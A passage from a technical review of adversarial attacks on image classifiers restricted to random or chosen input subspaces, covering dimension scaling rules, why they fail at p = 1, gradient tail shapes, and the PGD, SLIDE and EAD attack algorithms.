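The approximation can mislead when the gradient is concentrated on a few inputs. Suppose one weight is 1, all the others are zero, and the attacker may change a random 1% of the inputs. At p = 2, the approximation gives a dual norm of 0.1. The actual norm is 1 for the 1% of subsets that contain the important input and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.01. At p = ∞, the approximation gives the correct average but is still misleading, because it implies that a hundredfold increase in the budget would fully make up for the restriction. No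 increase helps in the 99% of cases where the attacker cannot change the important input.

### Tests on three networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on one ordinarily trained network for each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before the attack | Grid of budgets and values of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 98.95% | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 91.72% | 32 × 32 |
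| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 72.84% | 8 × 8 |

They spaced the budgets and subspace dimensions evenly on a logarithmic scale and ran 16 PGD steps for each combination. They attacked the whole validation set for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images for ImageNet. Each image had its own random set of changeable inputs.

The success curves for different k lie far apart when plotted against ε, because an attacker who can change fewer inputs needs a larger ε for the same effect. They almost coincide on all three datasets when plotted against εk/d for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/d}$ for $\ell_2$ attacks. Godfrey and colleagues also tried $\ell_2$ attacks on MNIST in uniformly random subspaces, which mix all the inputs, and the curves again lined up.

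They judged the agreement from the plots and did not measure the remaining error. Some of the agreement is automatic because all the curves start from the same error rate at ε = 0, so only the rising part of each curve tests the rule. A wrong exponent would be easy to see there. At k/d = 1%, using the $\ell_2$ scaling for an $\ell_\infty$ attack would misplace the curve by a factor of ten.

For ImageNet, that starting rate is about 27%, since inputs that were already misclassified count as successes. If those inputs stay misclassified, a reported success rate of 50% means the attack caused the model to misclassify about 31% of the images it had classified correctly.

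### Where the drop at 10% comes from

Godfrey and colleagues report that success falls significantly only when the attacker can change less than about 10% of the input dimensions. The rule has no such threshold, because halving k reduces the effective budget by the same factor whether k starts at 100% or 1% of d. A threshold can still appear when the original budget is larger than the attacker needs, because the first reductions in k remove only the surplus.

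The linear classifier from the previous section, with independent inputs and normally distributed weights, is an example. The table gives the share of inputs for which, according to the rule, an $\ell_\infty$ attack with ε = 8/255 exists.

| Share of inputs the attacker may change | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 51% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 11% | 67% |
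| 1% | 1% | 8% |

For the smaller input, the full budget is barely large enough, so success falls as soon as k does. For the larger input, halving k makes almost no difference, and success falls steeply only at smaller k. The 10% figure therefore depends on the network and the budget. It also depends on the norm, because an attack that still succeeds with a tenth of its effective budget can leave 90% of the inputs unchanged at p = ∞ but 99% at p = 2.

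### The trade-off between inputs and budget

To keep the same success rate when changing only $k$ of the $d$ inputs, the attacker has to multiply the budget by $(d/k)^{1/q}$. For $\ell_\infty$, this factor is 10 with a tenth of the inputs and 100 with a hundredth. For $\ell_2$, it is 3.2 and 10, respectively.

The restriction leads to similar changes to the image under both norms, although these figures show a much larger increase in ε under $\ell_\infty$. If the perturbation is spread evenly over k inputs, each changes by $\varepsilon/k^{1/p}$. Raising ε by a factor of $(d/k)^{1/q}$ therefore makes each altered input change d/k times as much as in an attack on all d inputs, for any p. When only a tenth of the inputs can change, each moves ten times as far under both norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm rises tenfold because it depends only on the largest change, while the $\ell_2$ norm rises less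 because fewer inputs contribute to it.

An attacker who can change fewer inputs can compensate by changing each one more, but only within the allowed range of pixel values. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 8/255 who can change only 10% of the inputs needs a budget of 80/255 to compensate. Below about 3.1% of the inputs, or 96 values on CIFAR-10, the required budget exceeds 1, the full range of a pixel value. Many pixels will reach their limits earlier, since few can move by the full range in the useful direction.

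Godfrey and colleagues suggest using the rule to assess risk. If an attacker is likely to reach only 50 of a model's 500 inputs, a developer could measure the success of an attack on all 500 and use the rule to estimate the success of an attack on the 50. This is reasonable when the 50 inputs resemble a random sample of the 500. If they include a sensor that affects the model's output much more than most inputs do, the rule would underestimate the risk.

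They also conclude that attacking k dimensions of a larger input is effectively equivalent to attacking a model whose data has only k dimensions. The required budget can have the same exponent of k in both cases, but it is larger for the restricted attacker. In the linear example, that attacker must overcome a score whose typical size is proportional to √d, while a model with only k inputs and weights of the same size has a score proportional to √k. For every p, the restricted attacker therefore needs √(d/k) times the budget needed against the smaller model, which is 3.2 times as much when k is a tenth of d.

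### Limits of the experiments

Most attackers who work in a subspace choose it carefully, but Godfrey and colleagues tested only random subspaces. They list this as a limitation, along with testing only image classifiers and only perturbations with $\ell_p$ limits. They consider such perturbations a narrow class of the test data that makes models fail.

Their main plots have no error bars. They meant to repeat each attack with the random subspaces reassigned among the images, but a coding oversight left the assignment unchanged. They hope the close agreement of the curves means the error bars would have been small. This is plausible because each success rate averages over thousands of images with different subspaces. For 10,000 images and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point. The plot for uniformly random subspaces on MNIST shows standard deviations from five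 passes through the validation set.

Using only one network per dataset is a more serious gap, since another training run could produce a more concentrated gradient. The tests also leave out adversarially trained networks. Rescaling slows the $\ell_\infty$ attack, so it may not find the strongest perturbation in 16 steps.

### Earlier theory for p = 2

The $\ell_2$ version of the rule is older. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what they call semi-random noise, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction within a random k-dimensional subspace. They found that its length is about

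$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

times the distance from the input to the decision boundary. If the smallest perturbation grows by this factor for every image, the success curve stretches by the same factor along the ε axis, which is what Godfrey and colleagues observed.

The proof for linear classifiers relies on symmetry. Projecting a fixed weight vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random vector onto k fixed coordinates. If the random vector has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so k of them add up to k/d on average. The actual sum is rarely far from k/d when k is large. For ten classes and k = 250, the bounds put the required perturbation between 0.85 and 1.22 times the predicted length with probability at least 97.8%, for any d.

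This result holds even if the gradient is not evenly spread. A random subspace mixes all the inputs, so it captures about the expected share of even a gradient with a single non-zero entry. Concentrated gradients cause a problem only when the attacker draws individual inputs at random.

Fawzi and colleagues extend the theorem to curved decision boundaries. For each point on the boundary and each side of it, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary at that point while staying entirely on that side. They define the curvature as 1 divided by the smallest of these balls' radii. When k is large and equal to 1% of d, their condition requires this smallest radius to be at least about 500 times the distance r from the input to the boundary.

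The condition is this strict because the restricted attacker has to travel about 10r, mostly sideways. Over that distance, a boundary with radius 500r bends by only about 0.1r. A more curved boundary could lengthen the required perturbation by bending away from the attacker, or shorten it by bending closer.

The prediction was tested by measuring the ratio of the smallest perturbation in a random subspace to the smallest anywhere, then dividing it by √(d/k). A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the result over 1,000 images.

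| Network and dataset | k = d/4 | k = d/16 | k = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The spread is widest for MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight. Random variation between subspaces also raises the average slightly. For a two-class linear classifier, it would add about 2% at k = 31 (CIFAR-10) and almost nothing at k ≈ 1,500 (ImageNet). The measured excesses of 10% and 4% probably come from curved boundaries or from a search that failed to find the smallest perturbation.

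Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate the curvature of the decision boundary in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through it. They found it nearly flat, apart from sharp corners where the regions of different classes meet. Their theorem allows these corners because it applies to each pair of classes separately.

One demonstration used a perturbation made only from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with d about 228 times k. The predicted length is about 15 times the unrestricted minimum. The actual perturbation was still too faint to see, and the network classified the altered picture as a pineapple.

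Godfrey and colleagues also compared their measurements with other predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies the εk/d scaling at p = ∞, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis implies the general exponent 1/q. A prediction that Godfrey and colleagues draw from Ali Shafahi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the data, because its exponent is zero for every p of 2 or more, which would make success independent of k. They do not call it wrong, because it comes from a chain of inequalities whose result might change with slightly different approximations.

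### Choosing a better subspace

Changes along most directions in a random subspace barely affect the model. Even an attacker limited to individual inputs can do better by choosing those with the largest gradient entries. If the entries are normally distributed, the largest tenth makes up 26% of the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, compared with 10% for a random tenth. The table shows how much the budget must rise to match an unrestricted attack on a linear model.

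| Inputs the attacker may change | $\ell_\infty$, random | $\ell_\infty$, largest gradients | $\ell_2$, random | $\ell_2$, largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 28 | 10 | 3.4 |

The advantage grows when the gradient is more concentrated. At p = 2, an attacker who may perturb along combinations of inputs can use the gradient as the only direction. To first order, this attack is as strong as an unrestricted one, but the direction suits only one image.

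Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, asked when attacks confined to one subspace can succeed on many images. The answer depends on α, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies within the subspace. An attack on a linear classifier needs 1/α times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. A random k-dimensional subspace has α ≈ √(k/d), so the attack needs about √(d/k) times the usual budget, as before. If the subspace is at right angles to the gradient, α = 0 and the attack cannot change a linear classifier's output.

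To find a better subspace, the attacker collects gradients from many images, scales each to length 1, and finds the k perpendicular directions that account for most of their squared length. Let $s_k$ be the average share of the squared length in these directions. For any α² below $s_k$, the share of images with less than α of their gradient's length in the subspace is at most

$$\frac{1-s_k}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

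This follows from applying Markov's inequality to the part of the squared length left outside. That part averages $1-s_k$ and exceeds $1-\alpha^2$ for every image that falls short.

For example, suppose ten directions hold 80% of the gradient's squared length on average. Then at least 73% of images have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace, and a linear attack on those images needs at most twice the unrestricted budget. For a 224×224 image, ten random directions would hold about 0.8% of the length, and the attack would need about 123 times the unrestricted budget.

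Attacks confined to a random subspace can still succeed in high dimensions. In the version published in 2023, Dohmatob and colleagues consider a linear classifier with standard normal inputs and a random subspace of √d dimensions. An $\ell_2$ budget of $d^{1/4}$ is enough to flip the classification of about 68% of the inputs in one class. For a 224×224 image, the subspace has 388 of the 150,528 dimensions, and the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is about 5% of the input's. They also cite SimBA, an attack that uses only the model's outputs, which succeeded on over 98.6% of ImageNet images while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates.

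For non-linear models, they prove lower bounds on the share of inputs that an attack can flip when the gradient is large enough and changes slowly enough. The results cover wide ReLU networks with random weights and two-layer networks whose weights barely move in training, but not fully trained networks in general, so they tested a trained LeNet on the MNIST digits 0 and 8. PGD in random subspaces did at least as well as the bound at every k they tried. They calculated that bound by treating the network's gradient as constant, so the experiment supports the linear approximation more than the theorem.

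In the same experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the gradient directions' covariance matrix was far above the rest, so the gradients of many images shared one direction. Adding that direction to images outside the sample fooled the models, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget. Such universal perturbations are subspace attacks with k = 1.

Other researchers learn the subspace from attacks that have already worked. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack on agents that choose actions using a learned model of their surroundings. The attack runs PGD on recorded video frames with 12,288 values each, extracts the main directions of the resulting perturbations, and uses only those directions to attack the agent while it runs.

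Subspaces can also transfer from one model to another. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients from a reference model and unrelated images to train a neural network that turns a short code into a full-size search direction. Using these directions in HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the median $\ell_2$ perturbation on an ImageNet vision transformer from 1.63 to 1.07. The original attack could already search every direction, so the restriction helped by focusing a limited number of queries on more promising ones.

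They argue that this works because perturbations have low rank. The gradient at any point combines at most as many vectors as there are classes, one for each output. But those vectors change as the attack changes the input, and taking the sign of the gradient usually produces a direction outside their span. The argument therefore doesn't show that $\ell_\infty$ PGD stays within one small subspace. Their measurements also show less compression than the term "low rank" suggests. They treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix and kept the largest 20% of its singular values, which measure how much each simple pattern contributes. This raised the median $\ell_2$ norm from 2.27 to 2.44, but the reduced version of a 224×224 channel still takes about 36% as many independent numbers to describe as the original.

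## Why the dimension law fails for p = 1

For p above 1, an attacker who can change only k randomly chosen input values out of d does about as well as an unrestricted attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon(k/d)^{1/q}$. At p = 1 the exponent 1/q is zero, so the rule gives a budget of ε for every k. An attacker who controls one value of a 224×224 RGB image would then be as dangerous as one who controls all 150,528.

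The prediction is wrong because the dual norm at p = 1 is the size of the largest gradient entry. A random set S of k coordinates contains that entry only with probability k/d. If S contains a tenth of the coordinates, the attacker misses that entry nine times out of ten and must use the largest entry in S instead.

The gradient used earlier, g = (3, −2, 1, 0), illustrates the error. When k = 2, the largest absolute values in the six possible pairs of entries are 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average 2.33. The rule gives 3, an overestimate of 29%, compared with 21% at p = 1.1.

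### Where the averaging breaks down

The rule is based on the fact that a random subset S holds, on average, exactly k/d of the sum $\sum_i |g_i|^q$. As q grows, the largest entry makes up nearly all of this sum. Each subset then holds either almost all of the sum or almost none of it, depending on whether it contains that entry, so the average is a poor estimate for both kinds of subset.

Godfrey and colleagues note that their derivation makes no sense as written when q is infinite, and suspect that taking the limit would lead to ∞/∞. The final formula has a well-defined limit, since $(k/d)^{1/q}$ tends to 1, but it fails for p = 1 because it treats the average subset as a typical one.

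Ranking the gradient's entries by size gives a better description. The probability that S misses all of the r largest entries is about $(1-k/d)^r$. If the attacker can change a tenth of the inputs, the largest entry in S has a median rank of 7th, and if only a hundredth, 69th. These ranks are the same for any gradient, so how much the restriction weakens the attack depends on how quickly the entries shrink down the ranking. If they all have the same size, the restriction has no effect and the rule is right. If only one entry is non-zero and S misses it, increasing the budget does not help the attacker.

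### If the gradient is normally distributed

Godfrey and colleagues replace $(k/d)^{1/q}$ with an estimate of how much smaller the largest of k entries is than the largest of d. They assume that the entries come from a standard normal distribution, so that the probability of a magnitude below x is F(x) = Φ(x) − Φ(−x). In a sample of n entries, on average one exceeds $F^{-1}(1-1/n)$, which makes this a reasonable guess for the largest. The ratio is then

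$$\frac{F^{-1}(1-1/k)}{F^{-1}(1-1/d)}.$$

MNIST images have d = 784 inputs. If the attacker can change only 78 of them, the ratio is about 2.49/3.22 = 0.77. The budget must then rise about 1.3-fold to make up for the restriction, compared with 3.2-fold at p = 2 and tenfold at p = ∞.

The estimate treats the two maxima as if they came from independent samples. Godfrey and colleagues admit this is false, because the k entries are among the d, and ask how to handle the step more realistically. The assumption does little harm, because the formula uses only a typical value for each maximum, and the overlap between the samples doesn't change either value. Using the average maxima instead gives a ratio of 0.79. The overlap does affect how the ratio varies between images. The ratio can never exceed 1, and it equals 1 for one image in ten because S happens to contain the largest entry.

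The largest entry grows very slowly with d. For large x, a standard normal variable has a magnitude above x with probability of about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-x^2/2}/x$. Setting d times this probability equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln d \approx \frac{x^2}{2} + \ln x + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The first term on the right dominates when d is large, so the largest entry is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln d}$. At MNIST's size this gives 3.65, compared with the more exact 3.22, because ln x is not yet negligible. The ratio of maxima becomes $\sqrt{\ln k/\ln d}$, which approaches 1 as d grows with k/d fixed. So for normally distributed gradients, the claim that k does not matter becomes true in the limit, but the convergence is only logarithmic.

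The same calculation shows that, as p decreases, the rule starts to fail slightly before p reaches 1. Most of the average of $|g_i|^q$ comes from entries of size around √q, which a sample of k entries is unlikely to contain once √q exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. The rule therefore holds only when q is below about 2 ln k. If k is a tenth of CIFAR-10's input coordinates, that limit is about 11, or p ≈ 1.1.

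### If the gradient has a power-law tail

The normal assumption largely determines the answer. Suppose instead that the probability of a magnitude above x falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, which is a power law with exponent α. Setting n times this probability equal to a constant shows that the largest of n entries grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$. The ratio of maxima is then

$$\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

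This has the same form as the rule for larger p, with α in place of q. The table compares the resulting budget increases with those for normally distributed entries.

| Gradient entries | Budget increase with 10% of inputs | With 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, d = 784 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Normal, d = 3,072 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Normal, d = 150,528 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Power law, α = 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
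| Power law, α = 2 | 3.2 | 10 |

At α = 2, restricting an $\ell_1$ attacker costs as much as restricting an $\ell_2$ attacker whose gradient is evenly spread.

A heavy tail also affects norms other than p = 1. If q is larger than α, the few largest entries dominate the dual norm, which then grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $n^{1/q}$. The exponent for a typical subset is therefore the larger of 1/q and 1/α. With α = 3, for example, the usual rule would fail for every p below 1.5.

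A heavy tail also makes the largest gradient entry vary more between random subsets of the inputs. For subsets of 78 inputs, the upper quartile of the largest entry is about 1.2 times the lower quartile if the gradient is normal, and 2.2 times if α = 2. When the loss of strength varies this much between images, rescaling ε by a single number cannot make the success curves coincide exactly.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues base their argument about how attacks grow with input dimension on the average gradient entry, and apply it to every $\ell_p$ norm. At p = 1, however, the largest entry matters, and it can grow relative to the average. From CIFAR-10 to a 224×224 image, the ratio of largest to average grows 3.7-fold if α = 3, compared with 1.24-fold for a normal gradient.

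### What real input gradients look like

Choosing between these cases requires knowing how large the largest entries in real input gradients are. The closest measurements come from research on saliency maps, which show the inputs that most affect a classifier's output. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient itself.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) describes a few pixels with much higher gradients than the average, and caps values at the 99th percentile so that they do not spoil the colour scale. Such high values are compatible with a normal distribution, since the largest of 150,528 normal entries is typically 5.6 times the average magnitude.

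*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports the gradient's Gini index, the measure of inequality that Duhme and colleagues applied to perturbations. The index was computed on the gradient of the predicted class's score and averaged over 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. For ordinarily trained networks, it was 0.54 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks raised these to 0.74, 0.68 and 0.53. The small rise on ImageNette may be due to a training budget of only 1/255.

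Normally distributed entries would have a Gini index of √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so all six gradients were more unequal than that. But the index depends on all the entries, and distributions with very different tails can have the same value. For each of the two CIFAR-10 figures, the next table shows three distributions that match it and the budget increase under each for an $\ell_1$ attacker with a tenth of the inputs. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the magnitude is normally distributed.

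| Distribution that matches the Gini index | Ordinary training (0.49) | Adversarial training (0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal for some inputs, zero for the rest | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lognormal | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Power law over the whole range | 4.5 | 6.4 |

The experiments at p = 2 make the bottom row unlikely, at least for ordinary training. The power laws in that row have exponents of about 1.5 and 1.2. With α = 1.5, an $\ell_2$ attacker with 1% of the inputs would need a budget about 22 times as large, instead of the ten times the usual rule predicts. Godfrey and colleagues' $\ell_2$ curves lined up under the usual rule, which suggests that α was about 2 or more in their networks. A gradient could still be roughly normal for most inputs and have a power-law tail with a larger exponent.

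Other gradients inside neural networks do have heavier tails than the normal distribution. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) tested how the gradient with respect to a network's parameters is distributed across those parameters. The tests accepted a power law in 81.8% of training steps and a normal distribution in only 0.3%. *Neural gradients are near-lognormal* (2020) found that gradients at hidden layers were close to lognormal.

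Neither result applies directly to input gradients. Each entry of the input gradient is a sum of contributions from many hidden units, weighted by the first layer, and such sums tend to be closer to normally distributed than their parts. But if the network relies on one region of the image, the entries there can be much larger than elsewhere, which makes the gradient's entries more unequal overall.

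The answer probably also depends on the model's training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Larger $\ell_\infty$ training budgets produced sparser gradients. One of the paper's sparsity measures counts entries below a fixed threshold, so it would rise even if every entry shrank by the same factor. The Hoyer measure is stronger evidence because it ignores overall size, and it showed the same trend. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks did not raise the Hoyer measure.

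Their explanation uses the dual norm. For two-layer networks, they prove that a close relative of adversarial training favours classifiers whose gradients have a small average dual norm, as the attack budget shrinks and the data and the network grow. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the dual norm is $\ell_1$, and penalising it tends to set gradient entries to zero, as it does with the weights of linear classifiers. The theorem holds for any norm, so training against $\ell_1$ attacks, whose dual norm is $\ell_\infty$, should instead keep the largest gradient entry small. The top-ranked entries would then be closer in size and k would matter less, but Lunk and colleagues tested only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$.

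A gradient's shape can also change abruptly within one training run, as it did when catastrophic overfitting began in Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments.

### What the p = 1 experiments found

Godfrey and colleagues ran their $\ell_1$ attack on the same three networks, again with random sets of inputs and 16 steps. On MNIST, the success curves nearly coincided when k was at least about a tenth of d, as the uncorrected rule predicts, but separated for smaller k. Multiplying ε by the ratio of maxima worked fairly well for the smallest k but overcorrected for intermediate k, moving those curves to the left of the unrestricted one. In that intermediate range, the restriction weakened the attack less than the normal calculation predicts, and a power law would predict even more weakening.

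At face value, this favours gradients in which no entry stands out. But this attack follows the gradient instead of aiming for the largest entry. With a linear loss and no pixel limits, its gain would be

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\|g_S\|_2^2}{\|g_S\|_1},$$

where $g_S$ is the part of the gradient in S. Both norms contain sums over S, and when k is large, those sums grow in proportion to k. Their ratio therefore hardly depends on k. For normal entries the gain is about 1.25ε, whether the attacker can change 78 inputs or all 784, while the best unrestricted perturbation on MNIST would gain about 3.22ε.

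This attack would therefore produce nearly coinciding curves for a wide range of gradients, including many with a dominant entry. That would also explain the overcorrection, since the ratio of maxima adjusts for a loss that the attack largely avoids. Pixel limits may explain why the curves separate at the smallest k. For example, eight MNIST inputs can change by at most 8 in total, however large the budget is.

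The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results have a more visible problem, because attack success fell at the largest budgets. A larger $\ell_1$ ball contains every smaller one, so the best available perturbation cannot become less effective as ε rises. The drop must therefore come from the search, and Godfrey and colleagues themselves suspected their optimiser.

They also tried the steepest-ascent step, which should be a better test of the theory because its first-order gain does depend on the largest gradient entry. It performed about as well as the original attack at small budgets, but it did poorly at large ones and failed on ImageNet, possibly because 16 steps can change at most 16 coordinates.

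The p = 1 experiments are therefore a weak test of the calculation. It would be simpler to measure the ratio of maxima directly, without running an attack. A researcher could compute one gradient per image, draw random subsets of its entries, and compare the largest entry in each subset with the largest overall.

### Why high-dimensional theories leave out p = 1

The exact theory of linear classifiers by Vilucchio and colleagues assumes p > 1 and sets budgets in proportion to $d^{-1/q}$. This scaling relies on the law of large numbers. When q is finite, $\|w\|_q^q$ is a sum of d terms, and dividing it by d gives an average that converges as d grows. The dual norm $\|w\|_q$ is then a constant times $d^{1/q}$, and the budget's factor of $d^{-1/q}$ cancels this growth.

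*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier version of the theory, in which the number of training examples grows in proportion to d. It shows that a trained classifier's error under attack then depends on only three averages over its weights: the average product with the true weights, the average square and the average q-th power. A maximum cannot replace the third average, because adding one weight to a list of d barely changes an average but can change the maximum completely.

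Letting q go to infinity in the finished formulas does not give the p = 1 result, because for normally distributed weights the constant in front of $d^{1/q}$ grows without bound, roughly as $\sqrt{q/e}$. The theory fixes q and then lets d go to infinity, which keeps q below 2 ln d, the point at which the largest entries dominate the norm. At p = 1, q is infinite and so exceeds 2 ln d for every d. The fixed-q and p = 1 calculations agree at q = 2 ln d, where $\sqrt{q/e}\;d^{1/q}$ equals $\sqrt{2\ln d}$.

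At p = 1, this scaling gives a constant budget. With that budget, attacks on classifiers with normally distributed weights still become more successful as d grows, but extremely slowly. For ε = 0.5 and inputs with a Euclidean length of about 1, an attack exists for 99% of inputs once d reaches about 7 at p = ∞, about 27 at p = 2, and nearly four million at p = 1.

For normal weights, a budget proportional to $1/\sqrt{2\ln d}$ would correct this, because the largest weight divided by $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ approaches 1. If the weights follow a power law, the corresponding scaling is $d^{-1/\alpha}$, but the rescaled largest weight still varies between classifiers however large $d$ becomes, so the success rate has no single limiting value.

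## Why the plain p = 1 attack searches poorly

At p = 1, the best step for a linear loss changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry, so T steps can change at most T coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues took 16 such steps on ImageNet, so their attack could change at most 16 of the 150,528 input values, or about 0.01%.

This also limits how much of the budget the attack can use. No value can change by more than 1, the full pixel range, so 16 steps use at most 16 units of $\ell_1$ budget, however large ε is. That would explain why the one-coordinate step kept up with the normalised gradient at small budgets and fell behind at large ones. Different ImageNet studies use budgets of 40 and 75, far more than the attack can use in 16 steps.

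Maini and colleagues point out that the attack can get stuck at the edge of the pixel range. If the pixel value selected for a step is already 0 or 1 and the gradient points outside the range, clipping cancels the step. The gradient then stays the same, so the attack selects the same value again at the next step.

### How the gradient changes after a move

A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so the best coordinate never changes. In a network, changing one input value also changes the gradient entries for the others. A move of size α in coordinate j changes entry i of the gradient by roughly $\alpha H_{ij}$, up to sign, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

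For example, suppose the gradient starts at g = (3, −2, 1, 0), and the loss flattens as each entry moves, so that it rises by

$$3\delta_1 - 2\delta_2 + \delta_3 - \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

With ε = 3 and no pixel limits, the best perturbation is (2, −1, 0, 0), which raises the loss by 5.5. An attack with α = ε first moves to (3, 0, 0, 0), for a gain of 4.5. The first entry of the gradient is now zero, so the second step changes the second coordinate, and the projection brings (3, −3, 0, 0) back to (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), for a gain of 5.25. There the first coordinate has the largest gradient again, so the third step and its projection lead back to (3, 0, 0, 0), and the attack alternates between these two points forever.

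With α = 1, the same attack finds the best perturbation in three steps. Short steps are practical with four inputs, but if the best perturbation of an image changes hundreds of values, the attack needs at least hundreds of steps, and each step requires computing a gradient.

### What attack libraries do

The PGD code in the documentation of CleverHans, a library of attacks, raises an error if the user asks for p = 1. According to the error message, the step "changes only one pixel at a time", so users should try a sparse attack instead. The advertrain package from the French research institute IRT SystemX includes a copy of the library's PyTorch version, which also rejects p = 1. The stated reasons there are the same problem with the step and the need to test a strong $\ell_1$ version rigorously first.

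The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another library, used the gradient divided by its $\ell_1$ norm as its step. A user objected on GitHub that the one-coordinate step increases the loss more for the same budget, and Goudout submitted a correction to both the one-step attack and PGD. The objection is right for a single step on a linear loss, but in PGD the correction introduces the same one-coordinate search that CleverHans blocks.

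### When every coordinate moves

At the other extreme, the attacker can move every coordinate at once and rely on the $\ell_1$ projection to remove the less useful changes. With sign steps, the projection can undo the whole step. Suppose δ has already used the full budget, and each of its non-zero entries has the same sign as the gradient there. A sign step with $\ell_1$ norm α adds α/d to the magnitude of every entry. The projection then removes this extra α by subtracting α/d from every magnitude, which restores the original δ.

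A step along the gradient itself makes progress, because the largest entries gain more than the projection takes away, but progress is slow if the step is short. With normally distributed entries, the largest entry for a CIFAR-10 image receives only 0.15% of the step's total length. The rest goes to thousands of other coordinates, and the projection later removes most of it.

### SLIDE

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, wanted an $\ell_1$ attack fast enough for adversarial training. Their Sparse $\ell_1$ Descent attack, or SLIDE, changes several coordinates per step:

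1. Compute the gradient g at x + δ, and ignore any entry that would push an input value past 0 or 1.
2. Find a chosen percentile of the gradient's magnitudes, and select the m coordinates at or above it.
3. Move each selected coordinate by α/m in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the total change is α.
4. Project onto the $\ell_1$ ball with Duchi and colleagues' sorting method.

The percentile and the input size determine m. The 99th percentile gives m ≈ 31 on CIFAR-10 and m ≈ 1,505 on a 224×224 image.

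Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with plain PGD by plotting the loss over up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE reached a much higher loss. It also beat a Frank–Wolfe attack. Tramèr and Boneh attribute that attack's weakness to its shrinking steps, which give too much weight to the first few moves. Each Frank–Wolfe iteration also adds at most one new coordinate, which is plain PGD's main limitation. The plots do not show how much robust accuracy would differ between the attacks.

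### A slower rival

For robust accuracy, Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with the elastic-net attack from *EAD* (2017). EAD has no fixed budget. It looks for a small perturbation by minimising

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where f is positive while the model still classifies the input correctly. The $\ell_1$ term pushes small entries to zero. Each step follows the gradient of the other two terms and then shrinks every entry by a fixed threshold, much as the $\ell_1$ projection does.

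The weight c balances fooling the model against keeping the perturbation small. The right value differs between images, so EAD runs the whole optimisation once for each value it tries, nine times by default. Matyasko and Chau identify these repeated runs as the main reason attacks of this kind take so much computation.

Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE on CIFAR-10 for 100 steps with 20 restarts and ε = 2000/255 (about 7.8). They discarded any EAD perturbation larger than ε. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if SLIDE, EAD and the pointwise attack all failed on it. The pointwise attack uses only the model's predicted labels.

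| Attacks used in training | SLIDE | EAD | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 19.4% | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$, stronger one per image | 63.1% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$, both for every image | 61.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |

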